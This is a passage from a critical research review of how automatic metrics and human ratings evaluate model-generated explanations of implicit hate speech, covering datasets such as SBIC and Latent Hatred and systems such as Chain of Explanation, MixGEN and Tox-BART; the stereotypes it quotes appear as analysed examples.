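Sap and colleagues note that small differences in automatic scores sometimes correlate only weakly with human judgement, so they also read a hand-picked set of GPT-2's outputs on the development set. They found that the model tends to write a stock stereotype about the group instead of what the post implies. It did better when the implied statement shared words with the post.

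The table below shows three of their examples. The scores are for the closest reference, calculated with the standard formulas.

| Post | GPT-2's implied statement | Closest reference | Sap and colleagues' verdict | BLEU-2 | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| predicts that an Islamist party's election win in Gaza will end elections there | Muslims are terrorists | Muslims are authoritarians | stock stereotype | 0.58 | 0.67 |
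| accuses liberals of only telling lies | liberals are stupid | liberals are stupid | correct | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| insults overweight women | fat people are ugly | fat folks are all the same | correct | 0.00 | 0.40 |

The stock stereotype about Muslims scores higher than the statement about overweight people, which Sap and colleagues accepted, and higher than GPT-2's overall test scores of 52.2 and 46.5. It scores this high because the "group are adjective" pattern is so short that a model matches two of the three words if it names the right group and adds any adjective.

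The examples are weaker support for the point about shared words. The post about liberals accuses them of lying, and one of the references is "liberals only speak lies", but GPT-2 wrote that they are stupid. That answer matches another reference, and an insulting nickname in the post hints at it, but it is almost as much of a stock phrase as the one about Muslims. Since Sap and colleagues chose the examples by hand and didn't count errors, we can't tell from their analysis how common the problem is.

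This has a plausible explanation, though. After the words "Muslims are", the most probable next word depends both on the post and on how often each word followed "Muslims are" in training. If the model captures little of the post's meaning, the training frequencies mostly determine the prediction, and greedy decoding picks the most common stereotype.

The annotation form may have made this worse. It asked which characteristic of the group the post "referenced or implied", which it explained as traits that US society, usually wrongly, associates with the group. A stock stereotype is a reasonable answer to that question, and so is a stereotype that the post mentions in order to mock it. In one post, the writer claims to be bothered by all-female casts but never to have noticed the hundreds of films they had watched without a single female character. This reads like satire of people who complain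 about all-female casts. The reference annotations are "women aren't good actors" and "women can't be in leading roles". Sap and colleagues list GPT-2's blank answer as a failure to pick up a subtle bias, but a blank answer seems defensible here.

In *HARE*, Yang, Kim and colleagues (2023) also criticise the references, but for giving the conclusion without the steps that lead to it from the post. Small language models may be unable to fill in those steps, though people usually can. Yang and colleagues trained five models on SBIC with and without the target groups and implied statements. Including these annotations improved accuracy at detecting offensive posts by only 0.2 to 1.8 percentage points.

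### Whose reading the references record

All the annotators lived in the United States or Canada. 82% were White, and 4% each were Asian, Hispanic and Black, so most of the stereotypes about Black or Asian people probably came from annotators outside the group described. Women made up 55% of the annotators. Wan, Kim and Kang (2023) report in *Everyone's Voice Matters* that 63% were liberal and 20% conservative.

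Pairs of annotators agreed on whether a post was offensive 76% of the time, which gives an alpha of 0.51, about halfway between chance and perfect agreement. They named exactly the same target group 80.2% of the time, for an alpha of 0.50. Sap and colleagues give no agreement figure for the implied statements, although a model's explanation has to match them.

For testing, Sap and colleagues took the majority label but kept every annotator's implied statements as references. One annotator's stereotype can therefore remain as a reference for a post that the other two considered harmless. Wan and colleagues give an example of such a split, a post that described feminism and contraception as part of a scheme to reduce the population. Two White women judged it inoffensive and a Hispanic woman judged it offensive, so the majority label is inoffensive.

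The form also showed where each post came from. People may well read a remark differently if they know it is from a white-supremacist forum. GPT-2 received only the text, so some references may depend on information that was not in its input.

Sap and colleagues acknowledge several of these limits. They take a US perspective on bias and power, and they classify 78% of the posts as White-aligned English and fewer than 10% as showing signs of African American English. They warn that annotators may be biased against a dialect or identity, and that systems built on the data could censor people. They want users and moderators to check the explanations.

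Sap's dissertation, *Positive AI with Social Commonsense Models* (2021), reports an experiment that supports the warning about dialect. In each of three conditions, five people rated each of 1,351 tweets on whether anyone could find it offensive, nearly the same question that SBIC's annotators answered. Without extra information, 42.5% of ratings of tweets in African American English were a clear "yes". This fell to 33.1% when the instructions drew attention to the dialect, and to 30.1% when they asked raters to consider the writer's likely race. Sap acknowledges that some raters may just have wanted to avoid looking prejudiced.

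Raters' beliefs can matter more than their race in how offensive they find a post. In *Annotators with Attitudes*, Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021) had 641 Americans rate 15 posts and fill in questionnaires about their attitudes. Five of the posts, such as "Where is white history month?", were prejudiced against Black people but contained no vulgar words. People who scored higher on a scale of racist beliefs rated these posts as less offensive, with a correlation of −0.51. The correlation for conservative politics was −0.37. Black and White raters differed only slightly, with averages of 3.85 and 3.59 out of 5. A second study, with 173 people and 571 posts, found a weaker association with racist beliefs.

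*ModelCitizens* (Suvarna, Chance and colleagues, 2025) found that whether outsiders tend to miss harm or to see harm that members of the target group don't depends on the group. The study collected ratings of 6,822 posts, half from members of the target group and half from other people, and the two sides disagreed on 27.5% of the posts. Outsiders more often missed harm in posts about Asian people, but more often saw harm where group members did not in posts about women, Black people, Jewish people and LGBTQ+ people. The 27.5% overstates the effect of group membership, because each side usually consisted of three people, and two sets of three people from the same group would also disagree on some posts. But chance doesn't explain why outsiders miss harm for some groups and see more of it for others.

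*The Anatomy of Socio-Demographics in Pluralistic Offensiveness Modeling* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the best reason not to overstate the influence of demographics. In three datasets, no single demographic trait explained more than 6.2% of the variation in how people labelled the same item. Two people from the same group agreed at most 3.1 percentage points more often than two people from different groups. Wang and colleagues split each judgement into what people in general think of the text, a shift associated with the annotator's demographics, and individual variation. Averaging over *n* people in a group divides the variance of the individual part by *n* but preserves the shift, so a small demographic effect can be invisible in single ratings and clear in group averages. This is compatible with the *ModelCitizens* results and with the strong correlations in *Annotators with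 Attitudes*, which used each person's average over several posts and measured beliefs as well as demographics.

SBIC averages the judgements of three annotators per post, which leaves a third of the individual variance in the averages. A more diverse pool would reduce any systematic skew, but most of the disagreement would remain unless Sap and colleagues also collected more judgements per post. Language models may not be good substitutes for the missing annotators. In *Human and LLM Biases in Hate Speech Annotations*, Giorgi, Cima and colleagues (2024) asked models to rate posts as people with particular demographic traits, and the models' biases differed significantly from those of real annotators.

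All of these studies measured ratings, so they don't show how much annotators' beliefs change the stereotypes they write down, which matters more for SBIC's references. Two people might both call the hiring sentence offensive, but one might write that women are less qualified and the other that employers treat women as less qualified. Matching either statement would raise a model's score on an overlap metric.

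## Chain of Explanation: a direct comparison of automatic scores with human ratings

Sap and colleagues warned that automatic scores can correlate weakly with human judgement, but they checked this only by reading a hand-picked set of outputs. Huang, Kwak and An (2023), in *Chain of Explanation*, measured the correlation for explanations of implicit hate speech. They scored a model's explanations with eleven automatic metrics and asked three research assistants to rate the same explanations. BLEU and ROUGE predicted the ratings poorly, though the sample was too small to rank the metrics with much confidence. The study also reports a large rise in BLEU, but most of it comes from giving the model part of the answer.

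### Latent Hatred

The tweets and reference explanations come from a dataset that ElSherief, Ziems and colleagues presented in *Latent Hatred* (2021). To find hostile language that keyword filters miss, they collected 4.7 million tweets from the most-followed accounts of American hate groups, then discarded those that a classifier marked as offensive or that contained a word from either of two lists of abusive terms. Only 3.2% of the remaining hateful tweets contain swear words, compared with 28.5% of the offensive posts in Sap and colleagues' corpus.

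Crowdworkers picked out the implicitly hateful tweets, but agreed less than 30% of the time on what kind of implicit hate each one contained. ElSherief and colleagues therefore trained three research assistants, who reached a Fleiss' kappa of 0.55 to 0.61. They used these six classes:

| Class | What it covers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| White grievance | casting the majority group as the real victims of racism | 24.2% |
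| Incitement to violence | displays of in-group power, praise for hate groups and their ideologies | 20.0% |
| Stereotypes and misinformation | linking a group with crime, terrorism or other negative traits | 17.9% |
| Inferiority language | implying that one group is worth less than another | 13.6% |
| Irony | sarcasm, humour or satire that demeans a group | 12.6% |
| Threats and intimidation | threats of harm, including loss of rights or opportunities | 10.5% |

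One of the milder examples of inferiority language is "It's not a coincidence the best places to live are majority white." In an ironic one, the speaker pretends to be horrified that Disney will have to hire Americans.

The smaller classes had very few tweets, so ElSherief and colleagues used a classifier to add more and took some posts from other datasets, including Sap and colleagues' corpus. The final count is 6,346 posts (Huang and colleagues give 6,358). For each post, two annotators named the target group and wrote an implied statement, following a pattern such as "*group* are ..." or "*group* do ...", so reference explanations usually begin with the name of the target group. This matters for Huang and colleagues' work.

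ElSherief and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 to write both the target group and the implied statement. With greedy decoding, the statements had an average BLEU of 42.3 across the two references and 59.3 against the closer one. The average against the other reference must have been about 25, so two annotators reading the same tweet often wrote quite different statements.

The same model scored much higher with beam search, which develops several candidate texts in parallel instead of committing to one word at a time. BLEU rose to 58.9 on average and 75.3 against the closer reference. ElSherief and colleagues generated three candidates and kept the "highest scoring", but did not say whether the score was the model's own probability or the match with the reference. If it was the match, part of the rise is an artefact of that selection. Either way, the same trained model can have a BLEU of 42 or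 75, depending on how it generates text and how the program combines the references.

### Telling the model the target group

Huang and colleagues trained five small models on this data, including GPT-2 and BART. In the baseline version, a model saw a tweet and learned to write the implied statement. In the Chain of Explanation version, the text had four parts:

1. "Given Text:", followed by the tweet;
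2. "Is the text hateful? Yes";
3. "The target group is:", followed by the group that the annotators had named;
4. "It is hateful because:", after which the model writes its explanation.

They call this a prompting method, but they also fine-tuned the models on texts in this format. At test time, the model still receives the annotators' target group. All five models improved, by 12.6 to 18.6 points on BLEU-1, which counts only single words. BART improved the most. Huang and colleagues then removed one part of the format at a time to find out what had helped:

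| BART | BLEU-1 | ROUGE-L | BERTScore | BLEURT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tweet only (baseline) | 43.2 | 33.1 | 58.3 | 46.3 |
| Full format | 61.8 | 52.6 | 70.6 | 54.9 |
| Without the lead-in phrases | 59.6 | 51.4 | 70.1 | 55.5 |
| Without "Is the text hateful? Yes" | 61.9 | 52.4 | 70.4 | 54.6 |
| Without the target group | 45.5 | 35.8 | 59.8 | 47.3 |

(These figures are from the paper's tables. Its abstract gives a rise from 44.0 to 62.3. The BERTScores look rescaled, since raw ones would normally be much higher.)

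Removing the hate label makes almost no difference, which is unsurprising because every tweet in the data is hateful, so the label is always "Yes". Removing the target group takes away 16.3 of the 18.6 points that BART gained on BLEU-1, and most of the gain on the other three metrics.

### Better explanations, or part of the answer?

Suppose the reference is "women are less qualified" and a model writes "they are bad". One of its three words matches, so BLEU-1 is 0.24 after the penalty for being too short. If the model is given women as the target group and writes "women are bad", the score doubles to 0.48. The second explanation names the group, but the model was given that information, so the higher score doesn't reflect any better understanding of the statement.

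A rough calculation suggests that this effect alone could explain the whole gain. Suppose an average reference has five words, two of which name the group, as in "black people". Getting those two words right adds 40 points to the BLEU-1 of one explanation. If the target group line led BART to use the annotator's exact name in an extra 41% of cases, the average would rise by the full 16.3 points even if the rest of the sentence didn't improve. This is plausible, since annotators vary between names like "mexicans" and "mexican people", and a model can't reliably predict which one the reference uses without a hint.

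But the target group can also help a model find the intended meaning. One tweet in Latent Hatred warns that white people will soon not be a majority anywhere. ElSherief and colleagues' GPT-2 named whites as the target and wrote "whites have been driven out of the country", while the annotator named minorities and wrote "minorities want to take over the world". If the model had been given minorities as the target, it might well have generated a claim about them that matched the annotator's reading. It is unclear how much of BART's gain comes from finding the intended meaning in this way, because Huang and colleagues don't score the group name separately from the rest of the statement. Rescoring the baseline's explanations with the correct group name at the start would also have helped to show this.

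The only example Huang and colleagues print doesn't suggest better explanations. The tweet begins "illegal immigrants are not americans", and the reference is "Illegal immigrants should get deported". The scores below use the standard formulas and this one reference.

| Explanation | Model | Told the target? | BLEU-1 | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immigrants are not citizens of the US | GPT-2 | no | 0.14 | 0.17 |
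| Immigrants are not Americans | GPT-2 | yes | 0.19 | 0.22 |
| Immigrants are taking over society | BART | yes | 0.20 | 0.20 |

Each explanation shares only one word with the reference, "immigrants", which the baseline generated without help. The other two explanations score higher only because they are shorter. GPT-2's second explanation mostly repeats the tweet, and BART's is a stock stereotype that the tweet doesn't mention.

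ElSherief and colleagues' results are another reason to be careful about the size of the gain. Their GPT-2 reached a BLEU of 58.9 and a ROUGE-L of 48.3 with beam search, without being given the target group. Huang and colleagues' GPT-2 reached 59.0 and 50.9 with greedy decoding and the true target group. The two papers may compute BLEU slightly differently, but changing the decoding method seems to raise the score about as much as providing the target group.

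Someone using such a system on new posts wouldn't have the annotators' target group labels. A second model would have to predict the target group, and its mistakes would carry over into the explanations. Huang and colleagues don't test the system with predicted target groups.

### Ratings by three research assistants

Raters scored each explanation from 1 to 7 for informativeness (how relevant it is to why the tweet should count as hateful) and clarity (how clearly it expresses its meaning). Huang and colleagues first used crowdworkers, but dropped their ratings because agreement was too low, with a Krippendorff's alpha of only 0.14. They then hired three research assistants to rate 100 randomly chosen explanations.

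They kept 68 of these, using a rule from an earlier study, *A Study of Automatic Metrics for the Evaluation of Natural Language Explanations* (Clinciu, Eshghi and Hastie, 2021). The rule counts a rating of 5 or more as good and a lower one as bad, and removes an explanation if the numbers of good and bad ratings differ by one or less. With three raters, this removes every explanation with a two-to-one split and leaves only those that all three rated good or all three rated bad. The removed explanations were probably mostly of middling quality, which would be the hardest for a metric to rank. Leaving them out probably makes every metric look better than it would in practice.

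Even after this, alpha was only 0.35. Better training of the raters might have helped a lot. For a follow-up, Huang, Kwak and colleagues (2024), in *ChatGPT Rates Natural Language Explanation Quality Like Humans*, put research assistants through training sessions and a qualification test, and got an alpha of 0.68 on human-written explanations from Latent Hatred. (The paper's main subject is whether ChatGPT could do the rating instead.)

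Raters gave the reference explanations an average of 5.20 for informativeness and 4.53 for clarity. BART's explanations, written with the full format, averaged 4.48 and 4.34. The references are therefore decent but far from ideal, especially in clarity, so a metric based on similarity to them gives high scores to explanations that resemble texts raters found only moderately clear.

Huang and colleagues report no human ratings for the baseline BART, which was never given the target group. This is the most important gap in the study, because the main result is the 18.6-point gain, and the human ratings don't show whether a reader would notice any improvement.

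### Which metrics agree with the raters?

Huang and colleagues took the median human rating of each explanation and calculated the Spearman correlation between these medians and each metric's scores. All the explanations came from one model, so the comparison is across individual explanations. The table gives the correlations for five of the eleven metrics, with approximate 95% intervals for a sample of 68.

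| Metric | Informativeness | 95% interval | Clarity | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU-1 | 0.31 | 0.08 to 0.51 | 0.15 | −0.09 to 0.38 |
| ROUGE-L | 0.32 | 0.09 to 0.52 | 0.18 | −0.06 to 0.40 |
| BERTScore | 0.34 | 0.11 to 0.54 | 0.26 | 0.02 to 0.47 |
| BLEURT | 0.50 | 0.30 to 0.66 | 0.41 | 0.19 to 0.59 |
| NUBIA | 0.48 | 0.27 to 0.64 | 0.35 | 0.12 to 0.54 |

NUBIA is a metric that combines several neural models to judge whether two sentences are interchangeable. The intervals are not in the paper. They come from a standard approximation, which transforms a correlation *r* to

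*z* = ½ ln((1 + *r*)/(1 − *r*)),

adds and subtracts 1.96/√(*n* − 3), and transforms the two results back. For ROUGE-L, *z* is 0.33 and the margin is 0.24, so the range for *z* is 0.09 to 0.57, which corresponds to correlations of 0.09 to 0.52.

The real intervals are probably even wider. With 68 explanations, any correlation above 0.24 would be significant at the usual 5% level, but Huang and colleagues mark BLEU-2's 0.25 for informativeness as not significant. Their significance marks for this scale would better fit a sample of about 55, which would make ROUGE-L's interval 0.06 to 0.54.

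A correlation of 0.32 is not much use for judging individual explanations. If the scores and ratings are roughly normally distributed, ROUGE-L would rank about 61% of pairs of explanations in the same order as raters, and BLEURT about 67%, compared with 50% for guessing.

BLEURT's correlation with human ratings is higher than ROUGE-L's (0.50 against 0.32). The difference could be statistically significant even though their intervals overlap, because both metrics scored the same explanations and some of the chance variation affects both. Testing it requires the correlation between the two metrics, which Huang and colleagues don't report. If that correlation is 0.6, the difference has a *p*-value of about 0.07; if it is 0.7, the *p*-value is about 0.04. BLEURT's lead is therefore suggestive, but it deserves little weight if BLEURT was picked out as the best of eleven metrics. BERTScore's lead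 of 0.02 over ROUGE-L is negligible, so this evidence gives no good reason to trust BERTScore more for informativeness, despite its ability to recognise paraphrases.

### How much do noisy ratings matter?

When raters disagree, even a perfect metric can't correlate perfectly with their ratings. The usual correction assumes that

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of the ratings).

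If we treat alpha as the reliability of one rater, the average of three raters has a reliability of 3 × 0.35 / (1 + 2 × 0.35) = 0.62. The square root of this is 0.79, so even a metric that tracked true quality perfectly would have a correlation of only about 0.79 with the ratings in this study. Correcting for this raises the correlation from 0.32 to 0.41 for ROUGE-L and from 0.50 to 0.64 for BLEURT. Medians of three ratings are a little noisier than averages, so the true correction may be slightly larger. Noise in the ratings therefore explains some of the weak correlation, but far from all of it.

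The correction multiplies every metric's correlation on a given scale by the same number, so it can't change how the metrics rank. It also doesn't make the ranking more certain, because the intervals widen in the same proportion.

The sample probably also contains few explanations that name the wrong target group, because BART was given the group for every explanation the assistants rated. No correction can fix this. The worked examples for BLEU and BERTScore showed that an explanation with the wrong group, "men are less qualified", can score higher than a correct paraphrase, but the study hardly tests how the metrics handle such errors. A metric's correlation with human ratings could be lower for a model that has to identify the target group itself.

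### Explanations of Bayesian networks

Clinciu and colleagues had made a similar comparison on a less sensitive subject. They asked people to explain, in their own words, diagrams of three Bayesian networks, which represent how some events make others more or less likely. One diagram showed that a burglary or an earthquake can set off an alarm. Other people rated the explanations for informativeness and clarity, and 142 explanations remained after some were removed. Each automatic metric compared an explanation with one that had received top ratings.

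| Metric | Bayesian networks, informativeness | Bayesian networks, clarity | Hate speech, informativeness | Hate speech, clarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU-1 | 0.31 | 0.24 | 0.31 | 0.15 |
| ROUGE-L | 0.29 | 0.21 | 0.32 | 0.18 |
| BERTScore | 0.37 | 0.33 | 0.34 | 0.26 |
| BLEURT | 0.39 | 0.34 | 0.50 | 0.41 |

These are also item-level correlations, and the two studies agree closely on BLEU-1 and ROUGE-L, which makes a correlation of roughly 0.3 with informativeness more believable. BLEURT ranks first in both studies, but its lead is smaller here and depends on the diagram. On the burglary diagram, its correlation with informativeness was 0.25, below ROUGE-L at 0.29 and BERTScore at 0.37.

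BLEU-1 ranked two of the explanations in the opposite order to the human ratings. "The alarm is triggered by a burglary or an earthquake" received the top rating of 7 on both scales but a BLEU-1 score of only 0.19. An explanation of another diagram, which ended with "cost then buys??", had median ratings of 2 and 1.5 but a BLEU-1 score of 0.28. BLEURT ranked the two correctly, with scores of 0.52 and 0.30.

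### Why BLEU worked so well for GLUCOSE

*GLUCOSE* (Mostafazadeh, Kalyanpur and colleagues, 2020) reports a Spearman correlation of 0.89 between BLEU and human ratings of explanations, which appears to contradict both studies above. GLUCOSE is a dataset of explanations for events in children's stories, such as a boy called Gage turning his bike sharply when a car turns in front of him. The explanations fall into ten categories and state what caused an event, what motivated it or what followed from it.

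The explanations are semi-structured. Each has a form such as "*cause* enables *effect*", and annotators fill in separate slots for the subject, verb and object, sometimes from a fixed list. For instance, an explanation of where someone was has to use "am", "is" or "are", and usually a preposition from the list. BLEU unfairly penalises correct answers that use unexpected words, and this format leaves much less room for such answers.

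Mostafazadeh and colleagues also chose test cases on which people agreed, admitting a case only if three annotators' answers had an average BLEU above 0.75 when compared with each other. On Latent Hatred, by contrast, GPT-2's statements scored 59 against one annotator's reference and about 25 against the other's. A test set built by the GLUCOSE rule would probably exclude most implicit hate speech.

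The third difference is what the correlation compares. Mostafazadeh and colleagues used corpus-level BLEU, which gives one score for a whole set of explanations, so 0.89 can't be a correlation across single explanations. They don't state the unit of comparison, but it is probably the average for each model in each category. Some models were terrible and others were nearly as good as people, which makes them easy for a metric to rank correctly.

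Their published averages allow a check on two of the models. GPT-2 without fine-tuning had average ratings of 0.6 to 1.2 out of 3 across the ten categories, while a fine-tuned version had 1.8 to 2.5. Over all twenty pairs of averages, the Spearman correlation between BLEU and the ratings is 0.81. Within the ten categories of a single model, it is only 0.33 without fine-tuning and 0.26 with it. Ten points are too few for a precise estimate, and these are averages rather than single explanations, but most of the high correlation seems to come from the difference in quality between the two models. Huang and colleagues rated only one model, so such a difference couldn't have raised their correlations.

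### Averages don't always agree with readers either

Most papers use BLEU to compare models, but other studies don't support a general rule that it is reliable for this and unreliable only for single explanations. *Does External Knowledge Help Explainable Natural Language Inference?* (Schuff, Yang and colleagues, 2021) compared models that explain whether one sentence follows from another. Among the models that people rated, BLEU scores ranged from about 19 to 29 and BLEURT scores also differed widely, but raters' judgements of whether the explanations were correct did not reflect these differences. These explanations were free text, like those of implicit hate speech, which suggests that GLUCOSE's fixed format and selected test cases mattered as much as the averaging.

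Shimorina (2018), in *Human vs Automatic Metrics*, calculated both kinds of correlation on the same data, the output of nine systems that turn database facts into sentences. For single sentences, the correlations ranged from 0.49 to 0.73, and all were significant. For whole systems, the only significant correlation was between the metric METEOR and ratings of whether the text conveyed the right facts, but with only nine data points, even a fairly strong correlation can fail to reach significance. The sentence-level correlations are well above Huang and colleagues' 0.31, perhaps because the database facts fix what a correct sentence has to convey and because the nine systems differ in quality.

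Open-ended explanations seem harder to score automatically, even with a much larger sample. *e-ViL* (2021) compares automatic metrics with human ratings for 3,566 generated explanations of answers about images. On one of its datasets, BLEU and ROUGE had no significant correlation with the ratings. The explanations in that dataset tend to be more speculative, so there are more ways to explain the same thing, as there are with implied meaning.

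So neither the item-level correlation of 0.31 nor GLUCOSE's 0.89 can replace the missing human ratings of the baseline when interpreting BART's rise from 43.2 to 61.8. The gain might reflect better explanations, but the ablation gives a simpler reason for most of it.

### Human ratings in newer work

Studies that use current models to repeat Huang and colleagues' comparison are hard to find. Recent studies of hate speech explanations more often have people judge the explanations directly, or test a new kind of metric, as *HateXScore* (2026) does with 600 explanations and three expert raters.

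Crescenzi, Muti and colleagues (2026), in *RAGing Against Misogyny*, tested explanations of implicit misogyny in English and Italian, with English messages drawn partly from Latent Hatred. Like Huang and colleagues, they gave the model extra information, but they retrieved it from Wikipedia, slang dictionaries and two feminist books instead of the annotations, which would have given away part of the answer. Two raters, both authors of the paper, preferred the explanations written with retrieved information in both languages. On the English data, however, retrieval didn't improve detection. The model recognised 96.6% of the misogynistic messages without retrieved information and only 72.3% with passages from the feminist books. Detection results alone would have made retrieval look useless or harmful.

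When their raters first judged the explanations independently, Cohen's kappa (kappa for two raters) was 0.45 to 0.51 on whether the text and the retrieved evidence supported an explanation, and only 0.29 to 0.33 on which explanation was best. After the raters discussed their disagreements and judged those cases again, agreement rose to 0.70 for English and 0.93 for Italian. That discussion makes the later figures weaker evidence of how clear the task is.

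For *Explain the Flag* (2026), 18 annotators rated explanations by two systems, one based on Anthropic's Claude and one on Llama. When a system misclassified a text, the annotators rated the content of its explanation poorly but often still found the writing fluent. They also noted that some explanations exaggerated how toxic a text was. Huang and colleagues' test could not include a well-written explanation of why a harmless statement is harmful, because Latent Hatred's implicit tweets are all hateful.

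The choice of raters may matter as well. Damo, Cabrio and Villata (2025), in *Beating Hateful Narratives on Social Media with Facts*, found that members of the targeted groups judged replies to hate speech differently from other people. Huang and colleagues don't report whether their three assistants belonged to any of the groups in the tweets.

A better test of the metrics would include explanations that are wrong in different ways. *Disagreeing Rationales* (2026) uses such a design for highlighted words. Five annotators judged 40 posts from HateXplain, chosen to cover every combination of a right or wrong label with right or wrong highlights. A similar test for free-text explanations could combine a right or wrong target group with a right or wrong implication, and check whether the mistakes that lower a metric's score also lower human ratings.

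## MixGEN, Tox-BART and later training methods: what extra information helps

Huang and colleagues raised BART's scores mainly by giving it the annotators' target group, which nobody has for a new post. Others have added information that a system can mostly get for itself, such as facts from a database, toxicity scores, or reasoning written by a larger model. Many of them report higher scores, but some of these gains disappear when the comparison is with a better-trained plain model, and others come from correctly leaving the explanation blank.

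### Three kinds of knowledge in MixGEN

*Explaining Toxic Text via Knowledge Enhanced Text Generation* (Sridhar and Yang, 2022) presents MixGEN, a system built from several copies of BART. BART's encoder turns a post into one vector per token, and its decoder writes text from those vectors. Each copy learned to write implied statements using one kind of knowledge.

"Expert" knowledge comes from the labels in Sap and colleagues' corpus, SBIC, such as whether a post offends a group. The system doesn't need these labels for new posts, because Sridhar and Yang trained BERT classifiers to predict them and used the classifiers' attention weights, a rough indication of which tokens a classifier relies on. If *h*ⱼ is BART's vector for token *j*, the new vector is

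*h*′ⱼ = *h*ⱼ + Σᵢ *a*ᵢⱼ*v*ᵢ,

where *a*ᵢⱼ is the weight that the classifier's *i*-th attention head puts on the token and *v*ᵢ is a vector learned in training.

"Explicit" knowledge comes from ConceptNet, a database of everyday facts such as "car is a vehicle". A program looks up the nouns, verbs and adjectives in a post and ranks the facts it finds, favouring rare words and facts with a high weight in ConceptNet. It then adds the top 20 to the end of the post as short sentences.

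"Implicit" knowledge is text from another language model. This takes four steps:

1. One BART model predicts the target group of each post.
2. GPT-2 completes up to 15 sentences about that group, with openings such as "The women were known for" or "The women worked as".
3. A second BART model learns to write these completions when it sees the post.
4. The same model then learns to write the implied statement.

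GPT-2 absorbed many stereotypes from the web, which is usually a defect but is useful here.

MixGEN combines six of these models, two of each kind. Each one drafts an implied statement, and a final BART model writes its own version from the six drafts, without seeing the post. On the SBIC test set, BLEU was 50.5 for plain BART, 63.7 with expert knowledge, 64.5 with ConceptNet and 68.9 with GPT-2's completions alone, which was close to MixGEN's 69.6.

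Sridhar and Yang did no human evaluation, partly to spare annotators from harmful content, and they list this as a limitation. They did sort the outputs for 200 development posts themselves:

| Outcome | GPT-2 baseline | Expert | ConceptNet | GPT-2 completions | MixGEN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 99 | 110 | 122 | 130 | 137 |
| Invents a stereotype where the reference is blank | 46 | 37 | 44 | 30 | 24 |
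| Writes nothing where the reference has a stereotype | 7 | 1 | 0 | 3 | 4 |
| Wrong target group | 11 | 11 | 10 | 10 | 8 |
| Right group, wrong or vague stereotype | 37 | 41 | 24 | 27 | 27 |

MixGEN's lead over the ConceptNet model comes entirely from inventing fewer stereotypes for posts with no implied statement. For example, one post jokes that a male contraceptive pill should be red. The reference and MixGEN's output are both blank, but the ConceptNet and completion models both generated the claim that women are promiscuous. On posts that do have an implied statement, the last three rows add up to 34 errors for the ConceptNet model and 39 for MixGEN, which is too close to rank them.

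The training steps may explain why the completion model invents less than the ConceptNet one. When the first BART model finds no target group in a post, the second learns to output nothing for that post. This gives the second model extra training on empty outputs before it is trained on implied statements.

### The gain depends on the plain model

Yadav and colleagues later retrained the ConceptNet and completion parts of MixGEN (they couldn't obtain the expert part) and compared them with their own plain BART. The two papers disagree about what the knowledge adds:

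| | SBIC: BLEU | SBIC: ROUGE-L | Latent Hatred: BLEU | Latent Hatred: ROUGE-L |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sridhar and Yang, plain BART | 50.5 | 47.6 | 46.0 | 32.3 |
| Sridhar and Yang, MixGEN | 69.6 | 66.9 | 46.7 | 34.0 |
| Yadav and colleagues, plain BART | 72.2 | 70.8 | 38.4 | 17.7 |
| Yadav and colleagues, MixGEN without expert part | 70.3 | 67.7 | 47.0 | 33.1 |

The MixGEN rows are almost the same in both papers, while the plain BART rows differ by up to 23 points. Knowledge seems to help a lot wherever plain BART did badly, and hardly at all wherever it did well. (BERTScore is slightly kinder to MixGEN. On SBIC it rises from 78.1 to 80.2 in Yadav and colleagues' version.)

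Yadav and colleagues suggest that hardware or random seeds caused the deviation from the original MixGEN results. Sridhar and Yang trained with only one seed, but a 23-point difference is large to come from the seed alone. Their plain BART may have needed more training, since it had only three passes through the data at a very low learning rate. The completion model trained on the same posts twice, first with GPT-2's sentences and then with the implied statements, so some of its advantage could come from the additional training. Giving plain BART as many training steps as the completion model would test this.

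### Toxicity scores and dataset labels in Tox-BART

Yadav and colleagues' own system, Tox-BART, adds labels to the post instead of facts. For its first configuration, they trained a BERT model on about two million online comments from the Jigsaw dataset, which annotators had rated for toxicity. The model scores each new post for toxicity, severe toxicity, obscenity, threats, insults and identity attacks. Each score is converted to one of two special tokens, depending on whether it reaches 0.5. For example, the threat score becomes a token for either "threat" or "not a threat". BART then takes the post with the six tokens attached as input.

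The second configuration adds the labels annotators had already given the post. For SBIC, these include whether the post is offensive and whether it targets a group, and for Latent Hatred, they include the class of implicit hate.

| | SBIC: BLEU | SBIC: ROUGE-L | Latent Hatred: BLEU | Latent Hatred: ROUGE-L |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain BART | 72.2 | 70.8 | 38.4 | 17.7 |
| Tox-BART with toxicity scores | 64.9 | 63.8 | 41.9 | 26.3 |
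| Tox-BART with dataset labels | 69.9 | 68.2 | 47.7 | 34.7 |

On SBIC, both configurations did worse than plain BART. On Latent Hatred, both did better, and Tox-BART matched MixGEN when given the dataset labels. But a system can't have annotators' labels for a new post. Yadav and colleagues also list the target group among these labels. If they included it, part of the gain has the same cause as in Huang and colleagues' experiment.

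It is doubtful that the toxicity scores give BART useful information about a post. When Yadav and colleagues replaced them with random numbers, BLEU on SBIC fell only from 64.9 to 64.7, and ROUGE-L rose from 63.8 to 64.3. Reversing the "severe toxicity" token raised BLEU to 74.6, the highest in the paper. Yadav and colleagues think that marking a post as extremely toxic pushes the model towards more explicit explanations. If they are right, the token works as an instruction to be explicit, and its accuracy hardly matters.

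### Random facts work about as well as relevant ones

If ConceptNet helps because its facts are relevant to the post, worse facts should lower the scores. Yadav and colleagues tested this by replacing the 20 most relevant facts with the 20 least relevant or with 20 random ones. They also repeated the test with StereoKG, a small database of about 4,000 religious and ethnic stereotypes collected from Reddit and Twitter. These are the BLEU scores:

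| Facts added to the post | SBIC, ConceptNet | SBIC, StereoKG | Latent Hatred, ConceptNet | Latent Hatred, StereoKG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 72.2 | 72.2 | 38.4 | 38.4 |
| Most relevant | 68.4 | 63.6 | 47.2 | 46.4 |
| Least relevant | 69.0 | 60.3 | 47.4 | 46.9 |
| Random | 69.7 | 60.8 | 48.3 | 47.3 |

In three of the four columns, random facts did slightly better than the most relevant ones. In the fourth, StereoKG on SBIC, the most relevant facts did about three points better, but even there BART did far better with no facts.

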